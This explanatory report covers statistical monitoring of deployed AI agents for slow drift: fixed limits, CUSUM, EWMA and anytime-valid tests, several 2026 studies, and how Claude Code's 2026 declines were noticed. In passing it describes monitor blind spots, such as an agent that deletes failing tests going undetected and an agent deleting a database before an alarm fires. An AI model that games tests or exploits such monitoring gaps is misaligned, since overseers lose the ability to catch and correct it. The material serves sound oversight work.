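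The two changes may be connected. If an agent becomes less reliable at data analysis, some users will stop giving it that work. The mix then shifts towards tasks that the agent still does well, which hides part of the decline. A change in usage can also raise the overall error rate when the agent has not changed. If data analysis grew to 60% of calls, for example, the rate would rise from 5% to 7.8%. Google Cloud warns that measured quality can fall because users behave differently, even if the underlying model is the same, and AWS tells operators to separate shifts in inputs from declines in output quality.

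One way to do this is to measure each task type separately and then combine the rates using the old mix. In the example, this gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 14 = 6.5%, which reveals the decline. The adjusted rate is noisier because a quarter of its weight rests on only 20 data-analysis calls a day. Its healthy standard deviation is about 2.0 points instead of 1.5, so a limit at three standard deviations would be 11% instead of 9.6%. The adjustment fails if the task types are too broad. If users begin to bring only simple bugs, the rate for "bug fixes" can hide a decline, as the overall average can.

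### The boiling frog study

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) measured how fast drift had to be before a monitor detected it. The agents were four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant) that had learned to move by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. They were not language models. The drift was in their sensor readings, and the trained agents themselves did not change.

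For each robot, Hong trained a small neural network to predict the next readings from the current readings and the robot's action. The score was the squared prediction error. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with the first 300 left undisturbed as a baseline. Hong then gave the velocity readings an error that grew by the same amount at each step. Hong tested 16 drift rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 runs for each combination of robot, detector setting and rate.

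Hong compared three families of detectors. The first raised an alarm when a smoothed average of the prediction error stayed a set number of standard deviations above the baseline for several steps. The second raised one when the error became more variable over 50-step windows. The third compared recent errors, without smoothing, to the 95th or 99th percentile of the baseline.

With all three, the detector went from detecting the drift in almost no runs to detecting it in almost all of them over a narrow range of drift rates. The position of this boundary varied with the robot and the detector settings. The table gives its range for the smoothed-average detector.

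| Robot | Normal prediction error | Drift rate at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 |

Accurate prediction didn't make slow drift easier to detect. Hopper's readings were the most predictable, but it had the highest boundary, meaning the drift speed needed to trigger the detector. Larger networks cut HalfCheetah's prediction error from 0.254 to 0.145 but barely changed its boundary, because the detector measures errors relative to their normal variation. Hong could predict the boundary from the detector's settings fairly well within one robot (R² from 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit), but much less well across robots (0.45). Doubling the alarm threshold would raise the boundary by about 35% for HalfCheetah and 155% for Ant.

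Drift below the boundary could still be detected in a longer run. Hong describes it as absorbed into normal variation and never detected, but each run ended 700 steps after the drift began. The added error keeps growing, so drift a tenth as fast would reach the same size after 7,000 steps. The tool-error monitor's boundary also depends on how long the operator watches. Within 30 days, the monitor raises an alarm in 84% of cases if errors rise by 0.1 points a day, but in only 11% if they rise by 0.01 points a day. Over 150 days, it does so in 89% of the slower cases, although a healthy agent would also have a 33% chance of a false alarm in that time.

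Drift sometimes caused a failure before the detectors had enough data to raise an alarm. At a drift rate of 0.05, Hopper fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, and no detector had raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. At higher rates, the signal was strong enough to trigger an alarm before the fall. Drift in a middle range was therefore fast enough to make the robot fall but too slow to be detected in time. However, Hopper was fragile to begin with and fell in about half of its runs even when there was almost no drift. HalfCheetah and Ant had no such middle range. An agent working with software could also cause harm before an alarm if it can do something irreversible, such as deleting a database, within a few steps of going wrong.

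Other results are harder to interpret. Detectors on Walker2d raised false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift. None of the detectors detected drift that swung back and forth instead of growing, which Hong attributes to positive and negative errors canceling. Squared errors can't cancel, though, so this explanation is incomplete. The comparison was also uneven, because at the same nominal rate the growing error ended up 700 times as large as the largest swing.

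Hong also reports that CUSUM, the accumulating method in Dubey's monitor, raised false alarms in over 95% of drift-free cases, and concludes that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to these prediction errors. A rate that high could also mean the threshold was far too low. Dubey, who set the threshold from healthy runs, got much lower rates in most tests.

For language-model agents, the study supports the general point that the same monitor can catch fast drift but miss slow drift. Its drift rates don't carry over to these agents, since they didn't even carry over from one robot to another.

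### Is drift that small harmless?

A sceptic could reply that drift too small to set off an alarm is probably too small to matter. Telemetry can change without harming the work. For example, a coding agent may make more failed calls because it has started running tests more often, and its fixes may be better as a result. Lowering the threshold to catch every small change would then waste reviewers' time.

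But a statistical limit measures how unusual a score is, not how harmful the behavior is. In the example, with a healthy error rate of 5%, the limit depends heavily on the number of calls.

| Tool calls a day | Alarm limit |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14.2% |
| 200 | 9.6% |
| 2,000 | 6.5% |

An 8% error rate would usually stay under the limit at 50 calls a day and almost always exceed it at 2,000, though the extra errors are just as bad at either volume for the person whose task fails.

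NIST separates control limits, which show whether a process is behaving consistently, from specification limits, which show whether the product will work as intended. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a tutorial from a statistics software company, has an example in which the two come apart. A car engine is designed to run between 90°C and 110°C. Its average temperature rises from 104°C to 110°C, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the temperatures follow a bell curve, the share above the design range goes from 27% to 50%. A chart with limits at three standard deviations would still need about 113 readings on average to raise an alarm. (JMP gives 119, apparently because of a slip in its arithmetic.)

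A small drop in per-step reliability can also do a lot of damage over a long task, because errors compound. If any mistake ruins the result, a drop from 99% to 98% cuts the share of 50-step tasks completed from 61% to 36%. Tool errors are usually less serious, because agents can often recover from them. The same rise in errors might therefore have little effect on one agent but greatly reduce the share of tasks another completes.

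The reply is strongest when the drift stops by itself at a harmless level. An operator who sees only that the score is under the threshold can't know whether the drift will stop there. In the tool-error example, the error rate is 6% on day 10, which may well be tolerable, and 15% on day 100.

Operators can check whether a fixed threshold is good enough for their own agents by working out the error rate at the time of a typical alarm. For the 200-call agent whose error rate rises 0.1 points a day, it is 7.2% if the operator acts on the first alarm and about 10% if the operator waits for alarms on three days in a row. If those rates are acceptable, the fixed threshold is good enough for drift at that speed. If they aren't, lowering the limit to two standard deviations would bring the alarm forward, but a healthy agent would then cause a false alarm about once a month instead of once a year.

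## Do monitors that accumulate evidence catch slow drift?

A monitor that adds up small deviations can catch a slight, lasting shift several times sooner than a limit on single observations, without raising more false alarms. This result assumes observations are independent and healthy behaviour stays the same. Agent telemetry often meets neither condition, and the few tests on language models have given weaker results than theory predicts.

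### CUSUM on the tool-error example

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Each day, the monitor expresses the score as z, its distance from the baseline average in standard deviations, and updates a running sum:

S = max(0, S + z − k).

The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds h. The allowance k makes a healthy agent's sum tend to fall. Because the sum can't go below zero, a long healthy period doesn't build up a negative total that later drift would have to offset. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the operator most wants to catch. The common default, k = 0.5, therefore targets a shift of one standard deviation.

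In the tool-error example, the error rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 points a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1.54 points. With k = 0.5, h = 5 and no random variation, the sum changes as follows.

| Day | Error rate | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5.7% | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | 5.8% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 6.2% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.54 | 2.51 |
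| 19 | 6.9% | 1.23 | 0.73 | 4.51 |
| 20 | 7.0% | 1.30 | 0.80 | 5.31 |

The alarm comes on day 20, while the error rate itself doesn't pass the fixed limit until day 47. This comparison overstates CUSUM's advantage, because random variation usually sets off the fixed-limit alarm by day 22. With the same variation, the median CUSUM alarm comes on roughly day 17, so the gain is about five days, or 20 failed calls. CUSUM's alarm is also harder to dismiss, because S tends to keep climbing for as long as the drift continues, while the fixed-limit alarm usually stops the next day.

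A smaller k helps catch slower drift sooner. Bourazas gives pairs of settings with the same average run length on healthy data. For an average run length of 1,000 days, h is 5.071 if k = 0.5 and 8.585 if k = 0.25. Without random variation, both settings catch the rise of 0.1 points a day on day 20. If the rate rises by only 0.02 points a day, the setting with k = 0.5 raises an alarm on day 66 and the one with k = 0.25 on day 56.

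The threshold h has a large effect on false alarms and a small one on delay. For a CUSUM that watches only for increases, the average run length on healthy data is approximately

(eˣ − x − 1) / (2k²), where x = 2k(h + 1.166).

With k = 0.5, raising the alarm threshold h from 5 to 6 lengthens the average time between false alarms from about 940 days to about 2,570. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes only about two days longer.

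CUSUM also estimates when the change began, as the day after S was last zero. In the example, that is day 8, a week after the drift actually began, because the drift was at first smaller than the allowance. An operator looking for the cause should therefore also check what changed shortly before the estimated date.

Bourazas cites a proof that, for a given average run length on healthy data, no chart detects a shift of size 2k faster on average than CUSUM. The proof covers a sudden shift of known size in independent observations, so it doesn't show which chart is best for a gradual shift. Detection on real scores can also be much slower than the theoretical minimum. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* calculates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false alarm rate, but its best CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens.

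### Exponentially weighted charts and the standard run lengths

An exponentially weighted chart, or EWMA, smooths the score instead of summing it:

E = λz + (1 − λ)E.

The chart's score is a moving average that gives each new day's value a weight of λ and older values progressively less. A smaller λ keeps older values influential for longer, and at λ = 1 the score is the current day's value. After the first few days, the alarm limit is L√(λ/(2 − λ)) standard deviations from the baseline average, where the multiplier L sets the false alarm rate. The rolling baseline that absorbed the drift used similar averaging, but here the moving average is the score, and the monitor compares it with a frozen baseline.

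The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and for EWMA with λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938. The row for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation comes from JMP, which gives no figure for EWMA. All the charts detect shifts in both directions.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation limit | CUSUM | EWMA |
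|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 | – |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM catches the half-deviation shift four times as fast as the fixed limit and raises fewer false alarms. The fixed limit does better only when the shift is very large. EWMA performs almost the same as CUSUM, and without random variation both raise an alarm on day 20 of the tool-error ramp. An operator can reasonably choose whichever of the two is easier to explain to the people who receive the alarms.

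These run lengths are measured in observations, so an operator who copies h = 5 from a daily chart to a per-session chart will get many more false alarms per month. At 200 sessions a week, 465 observations take a little over two weeks.

After fixing a problem, the operator can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero, in case the fix didn't work. According to the same chapter, this cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35, and shortens the healthy run length only from 465 to 430.

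### Tests that stay valid however often the operator looks

Every chart in the table eventually raises a false alarm on a healthy agent. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the chance of ever raising one. If an operator sets the limit at 5% and checks after every session for years, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5% as long as the test's assumptions hold.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, so if nothing has changed, an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever going off.

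*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses this idea in PITMonitor, which checks whether a model's predictions stay calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a range of likely durations for each session. PITMonitor records where the real duration falls in that range, as a number from 0 to 1, and ranks that number among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. If sessions start to run longer than predicted, high ranks become more common, and the monitor learns to bet on them. Because a change could begin at any time, the monitor divides its stake among all possible starting points.

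Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. PITMonitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others.

| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 77 observations | 27 |
| Gradual, over 500 observations | 189 | 27 |
| Local, expanding in three stages | 1,919 | 115 |

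ADWIN, an earlier detector that compares the older and newer parts of an adjustable-length window, was faster in every test and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. PITMonitor has the advantage in longer use, because if ADWIN kept raising false alarms at the same rate, about 30% of healthy streams would have one within 100,000 observations. Several other detectors raised false alarms in over 89% of streams, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, did so in 99.6%. Farran ran them at their library's default settings, so these results mainly show that the defaults didn't suit the data.

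PITMonitor can miss slow drift because observations made after the change join the pool used for ranking, so the new behaviour gradually starts to look normal. The monitor has to detect the change before that happens. A long healthy history makes this harder, because the bets are by then tuned to the old pattern and those that start later get less weight. The bet that starts at observation 100 gets only 1/10,100 of the total weight, and would have to grow about 200,000-fold to set off an alarm by itself. PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, and its guarantee assumes that healthy observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution.

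*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests whether performance has become unacceptably bad, rather than whether anything has changed. It combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a model judge marks 20% of 1,500 sessions as failures. On another 100 sessions, human reviewers find 18% failures and the judge finds 15%. The judge seems to underestimate the failure rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 23%. The monitor computes an anytime-valid lower bound on the average failure rate since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original rate plus a tolerance. Because the human labels correct the judge's bias, the guarantee holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge delays the alarm.

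Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small model answering questions, with 1 human label and 15 automatic ones at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only the human labels. With the strongest judge, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450. The automatic labels helped, but the alarm still came roughly 170 to 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit. The usual false-alarm budget in these experiments was 25%, and a stricter one would have delayed the alarm further.

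The average since monitoring began also reacts slowly to late drift. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and an agent's failure rate jumps by 10 points after 100 healthy weeks. Even with perfect labels, the average takes another 100 weeks to pass the tolerance. Restarting the monitor regularly would avoid this, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

*Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for the Python library glide, shows this delay in a simulation of gradual drift. An assistant has 100 conversations a week, and people review 20 of them. Its rate of invented answers stays at 28% for 15 weeks, then climbs by 35 percentage points over 30 weeks. The operator's limit is 30%. The accumulating monitor raises its alarm in week 38, when the weekly rate is already about 55%. Checking each week separately raises an alarm in week 10, before the drift starts,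 and gives four false alarms over 50 weeks in a run without drift. These are single simulated runs, and the accumulating monitor was set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm.

### Memory measured in seconds or in steps

A monitor that accumulates evidence needs some way to reduce its running total. CUSUM subtracts k after each observation, while other monitors discount old evidence as time passes. Modgil found that this choice can determine whether a monitor sounds its alarm constantly or never.

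Modgil's eight-rule monitor keeps a "frustration" score between 0 and 1, and any excess over a resting level of 0.1 halves every 150 seconds. Modgil replayed the same 20 coding sessions with different intervals between actions, and the monitor raised an alarm after every action that left the score at 0.7 or higher.

| Seconds between actions | Sessions that reached 0.7, out of 20 | Median alarms per session |
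|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 150 to 600 | 0 | 0 |

Every session reached the threshold and stayed above it when actions were one second apart, but none reached it when they were two and a half minutes or more apart. Modgil describes the monitor as silent at intervals of 60 seconds or more, although one session still crossed the threshold at 60 seconds.

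The level climbs when actions come quickly and falls when they come slowly, even if the agent does the same things. At the threshold, the level is 0.6 above its resting value. From there, fading removes about 0.003 in one second and about 0.15 in 60 seconds, while the average action adds between 0.015 and 0.036, depending on the session.

Modgil then built a simpler monitor that adds 0.15 for each tool error and fades at the same speed, and it showed the same switch. A per-step CUSUM on the same errors, with k = 0.10 and h = 1, gave identical alarms at every interval because time doesn't appear in its formula. Those alarms weren't necessarily useful, though. The sum tends to rise without limit whenever the error rate is above 10%, and the rates in the 20 sessions ranged from 9% to 64%. With those settings, CUSUM can also become a constant alarm, so the operator still has to set k above the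 healthy error rate.

The paper includes several corrections. Modgil's earlier study reported constant alarms and attributed them to agents building up frustration faster than it fades. An audit found that the replay software had always passed a time step of zero, so nothing ever faded. The first version of the new paper also said that he measured the speed of real agents with a logging hook in Claude Code, but the timings came from a simple loop running gpt-5.4-mini. The correction didn't change the timings themselves, which covered 65 intervals in five sessions and had a median of 1.53 seconds.

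He also withdrew two interpretations. The intervals at which the two fading monitors switched were correlated across sessions (0.53), but only because both depended on the error rate. The first version had also claimed that real coding agents work fast enough to cause constant alarms. The corrected version limits this claim to the agent he timed and reports that, in a companion study, a production system with stronger models acted more slowly, and its shorter sessions gave the monitor too little evidence instead of too much.

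An operator can avoid the problem by counting steps or sessions instead of seconds. An operator who prefers evidence to fade with elapsed time should log the intervals between actions and recalibrate when those intervals change, for example after adding a human approval step.

### Detectors moved to other models

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested accumulating detectors on 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the user reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked a question with an exact answer. Some conversations stayed at one level of difficulty, while others became harder at turn 34 or 51. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations, 18 with changes in difficulty and 12 without.

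When the models saw the full conversation history, accuracy fell from about 60% to about 10% within 20 turns, even in conversations that never became harder, so there was no healthy period from which to learn a baseline. For accuracy, most detector settings had no threshold that met the 5% false-alarm budget. For the other scores, the detectors caught at most 11% of the planned changes within 33 turns.

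Şenol also replaced the conversation history with a correct summary of the current state, which prevented the early collapse. He developed the alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on average accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A separate threshold rule used the logical coherence of the replies. On Llama, it raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changing conversations and 6 of the 12 unchanging ones, which is little better than chance. On Gemma, it raised alarms in 16 of the 18 changing conversations and 3 of the 12 unchanging ones.

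The design of the CUSUM monitor caused part of the delay. It averaged the last 20 turns and then ignored its first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first change came at turn 34 in 12 of the 18 changing conversations. Şenol later removed this delay by applying CUSUM to the individual turns, with turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. With thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, the new version detected 14 of 18 changes on Llama and 15 of 18 on Gemma.

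The later result is much better, but Şenol designed that version after seeing the first one fail. On Llama, it also raised alarms in 3 of 12 unchanging conversations, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the false alarm rate were 5%. The 12 unchanging GPT-4o-mini conversations had produced no alarms, but Şenol calculates that this result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 22%. Most operators also can't compute accuracy, because it requires the right answer to every question. The same CUSUM on coherence, which doesn't need the answers, detected only 5 changes on Llama and 8 on Gemma. When both scores raised alarms in a conversation on these two models, the coherence alarm usually came later.

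A programming error prevented ADWIN, another detector in the study, from ever raising an alarm. Şenol reports that corrected runs did not change the conclusions.

The study's most useful result for operators is probably its calculation of how large a drop in accuracy a single conversation can reveal. In simulations with an initial accuracy of 80%, a detector watching one conversation had an 80% chance of catching a drop within 33 turns only if accuracy fell by about 50 points. The planned changes lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points. Averaging 6 conversations at each turn reduced the detectable drop to 20 points, and averaging 18 reduced it to 10. An operator looking for slow drift should therefore pool many sessions before accumulating the evidence over days.

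### When false alarms accumulate too

Suppose a flaky test server makes tool errors more common for several days at a time. Each bad day makes another more likely, which statisticians call positive autocorrelation, so the deviations add up instead of cancelling out. Bourazas describes a CUSUM with an average run length of 200 on independent healthy data. The average run length falls to 38 when each day carries over half of the previous day's deviation.

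The usual remedy is to predict each day from the previous one and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. This restores the false alarm rate but also removes part of the drift. If half of yesterday's deviation carries over, the prediction includes half of any lasting shift, so only the other half remains in the errors. Raising h instead avoids this loss of signal but delays detection. It is also difficult to check h directly, because an operator who wants one false alarm a year would need several years of healthy data in their original order. The operator will usually have to rely on simulation.

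A small error in the baseline has a similar effect. An estimate of the healthy error rate from 30 days of data is typically off by 0.28 points. If it is too low by that much, the CUSUM adds a small excess every day, and its average time to a false alarm drops from about 940 days to about 220. A fixed limit three standard deviations above the baseline is less sensitive to the same error, and its average drops from about 740 days to about 410. A monitor that accumulates evidence therefore needs a longer baseline period than a fixed limit does.

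Healthy behaviour can also change permanently, for example when the mix of tasks shifts. If data analysis grows from 25% to 30% of tool calls in the earlier example, the overall error rate rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the standard CUSUM raises an alarm after an average of 139 days. Adjusting the score for the task mix prevents such alarms, while raising h only delays them.

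*KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for medical risk models, shows that a CUSUM's errors can be spread unevenly across data streams. It tested the CUSUM on 48 simulated streams, one for each combination of 16 diseases and three random seeds (the numbers that fix a simulation's chance variation). At a threshold of six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from 5 of the 16 streams with one seed, while 7 of the 8 missed changes came from streams with another seed. The study recommends no default threshold and advises operators to choose an average run length in advance and calibrate on healthy data from their own population.

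### Scores that carry no trace of the drift

Accumulating evidence magnifies a small difference between healthy and degraded behaviour. If the average score doesn't change, more data cannot help, whatever the values of k and h. A CUSUM of the three signals in the date-parser example would stay near zero for an agent that deletes failing tests. Dubey's CUSUM monitor missed slow goal changes for a similar reason.

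In Şenol's conversations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% while the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and the coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model had apparently settled on a wrong record of the situation and kept reasoning from it consistently. A monitor that triggers when replies become less similar would move further from triggering as the model got worse. In a comparable case for CUSUM from Bourazas, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in the unmonitored direction lengthens the average wait for an alarm from 200 observations to about 970. A monitor that covers both directions would eventually detect the change, but the operator couldn't tell from the score whether the agent had improved or declined.

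A log can omit the events a monitor needs to detect drift. Modgil notes that Claude Code has separate hooks for successful and failed tool calls. The first release of his logger used only the hook for successes, so it never recorded a failed command. An error rate computed from such a log would be zero every day. Operators can check for this by making a tool fail on purpose and confirming that the monitor's score changes.

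### A fast and a slow detector together

CUSUM is slower than a simple limit when the change is very large, so *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* notes that engineers often run both. The cost is more false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms independently, their rates add up:

1 / joint run length = 1 / first run length + 1 / second run length.

Adding the daily false-alarm rates of the standard CUSUM and a limit at three standard deviations gives 1/465 + 1/370, or one false alarm every 206 days on average. The true interval is somewhat longer, because one extreme day can set off both detectors.

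Widening the simple limit to 3.5 standard deviations makes false alarms less frequent. The simple limit alone then raises one about every 2,150 days, and the two detectors together raise one about every 380 days, which is close to the fixed limit's original rate. The detectors complement each other well at this setting.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Limit at 3.5 alone | CUSUM alone |
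|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 724 days | 38 days |
| 4 | 1.4 days | 2.0 days |

With one score a day, the fast detector saves less than a day even on the large shift. It is more useful on a shorter time scale, for example as a limit on each session, alongside a CUSUM of daily averages. A broken tool then sets off an alarm within the session, and the CUSUM is used to detect slow decline. But the session limit might raise ten false alarms a week, as in the earlier example with 200 sessions, compared with one every year or two from the CUSUM. If both kinds of alarm go to the same inbox, engineers may dismiss the rare CUSUM alarm along with the rest, so the operator should report it separately.

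Farran suggests a similar pairing of PITMonitor with a faster detector for brief problems, but warns that it weakens the false-alarm guarantee. The 5% limit covers only PITMonitor's own alarms. If the other detector is an ordinary chart, the pair will raise a false alarm on any healthy agent that runs long enough.

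## How were declines in a deployed coding agent noticed in 2026?

Users complained twice in early 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse, and both times the company found something to fix. In January, a small public benchmark also pointed to a decline. In March and April, the most detailed evidence came from one engineer's session logs.

### A daily benchmark in January

MarginLab's public tracker gives Claude Code 50 software-engineering tasks a day from SWE-Bench-Pro and reports the share it solves. In *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, qwesr123 traces the idea to Anthropic's September 2025 account of earlier faults. The tracker uses the ordinary command-line product, so its score can fall because of the model or the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts and tools.

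In late January, MarginLab compared its results with a baseline pass rate of 58%. It counted a 30-day average of 54% over 655 runs as a significant drop, but not a single day at 50%. The binomial formula used earlier for the tool-error rate leads to the same conclusions. For a pass rate p over n runs, the 95% limits are p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Period | Runs | Limits around 58% | Observed change |
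|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | ±13.7 points | −8 points |
| One full week | 350 | ±5.2 points | – |
| 30 days | 655 | ±3.8 points | −4 points |

An agent with a steady pass rate of 58% would score 50% or lower on about one day in six. The tracker's author told Hacker News readers that the daily intervals were "quite large and not super useful", and that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. In a longer discussion copied by frontpage, a co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Running them five times a day would narrow the daily limits to ±2.5 points but cost at least $3,000 a day at the same prices.

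The 30-day result was only just significant at the 5% level. A steady agent would stray that far from 58% about 3.8% of the time, and MarginLab was also running daily and weekly tests at the 5% level. Over a month, 30 independent daily tests have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, in either direction. Adding four weekly tests and a monthly one would raise that to about 83% if they were independent too. Correcting only for the three time scales would lower the threshold from 5% to about 1.7%, and the 30-day result, at 3.8%, would no longer be significant.

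One commenter objected that MarginLab's limits treated the 58% baseline as exact, although it was also an estimate. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about 14% of the time. The baseline would need about 5,500 runs, or 110 days of testing, for that gap to be significant at 5%. Another commenter noted that the published series began on 8 January, several weeks after the release of Opus 4.5, the model under test. If the first days went well by chance, later results would look like a decline.

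The binomial formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If MarginLab repeats the same 50 tasks, this overstates the variation and makes the tracker look less sensitive than it is. Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of them, never solves 12, and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but the daily standard deviation is 4.2 points instead of 7.0. MarginLab could measure the real variation by running the whole set several times in one day.

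An engineer on the Claude Code team replied in the same discussion that Anthropic had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. The tracker made 50 runs a day, so the fault affected at most about 150 of the 655 runs. If Claude Code had scored 50% on all three days, the 30-day average would have fallen by 1.8 points. For the average to fall by 4 points, the score would have had to drop to about 40% on those days, which is below the daily limit. The tracker may have caught part of a real problem, but the fault probably doesn't explain the whole drop. In reply to a question, the engineer said that Anthropic tests for degradation internally, but that this isn't easy because people use harnesses for such varied tasks.

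### Three changes in March and April

The second episode lasted longer. Fortune (2026) describes users who cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. The company eventually blamed three changes in its coding products, and its API was unaffected.

The first concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. The second was a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. Both affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The third was a line in the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final reply. It affected those two models and the new Opus 4.7.

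| Change | Introduced | First complaints | Public explanation | Reversed or fixed | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March | Soon after release | Notice in the product at release; defended on 6 April; called the wrong tradeoff on 23 April | 7 April | 34 |
| Reasoning-history bug | 26 March | Undated reports of forgetfulness and repetition | 23 April | 10 April | 15 |
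| Word limits | 16 April | No separate date given | 23 April | 20 April | 4 |

bcherny, the account of Boris Cherny from the Claude Code team, dates the effort change to 3 March, a day earlier than the company's later account. A copy of bcherny's reply stored on 6 April dates the public defence of that change. As a consultant quoted by LeadDev pointed out, the full explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

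Anthropic began looking into reports of decline in early March but at first could not easily tell them from normal variation in user feedback. The three changes responsible affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was in effect between 10 and 16 April. Each was a step change with a known date, but a user could easily have mistaken their combined effect for slow drift with good and bad spells.

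### Why internal tests missed them

Anthropic's tests detected that lower effort led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade, but many users disagreed. No threshold could have settled whether it was, because that depends on how much a user values quality over speed.

The bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request, so the model has a record of why it made its edits. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of recent input, which makes the next request cheaper, and discards it after a period of inactivity. The change that caused the bug was supposed to remove old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because the cached copy would be gone by then. But it removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the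 session. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even its reasoning from the current turn.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week.

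Few sessions sit idle for an hour, so the bug would barely change the average success rate over all sessions. If it affected 5% of sessions and cut their success rate from 60% to 40%, the overall rate would fall by one percentage point. Cache misses would probably have been a better signal, because the bug changed the input on every turn and caused repeated misses, whereas a healthy session might have one miss after a long break. Anthropic believes these repeated misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

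The word limits passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus models.

### One engineer's logs as a monitor

On 2 April, AMD's AI director, Stella Laurenzo, filed a public issue calling Claude Code unusable for complex engineering. The issue drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, as TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports.

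*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Ben Vanik, whom Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits with the data analysis, had Claude Opus 4.6 produce the write-up from his own logs. The figures on unread edits used with the date-parser example come from this write-up, which works much like that example's monitor but has no threshold.

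| Signal | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 Mar | 8 – 23 Mar | 24 Mar – 1 Apr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to unread files | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
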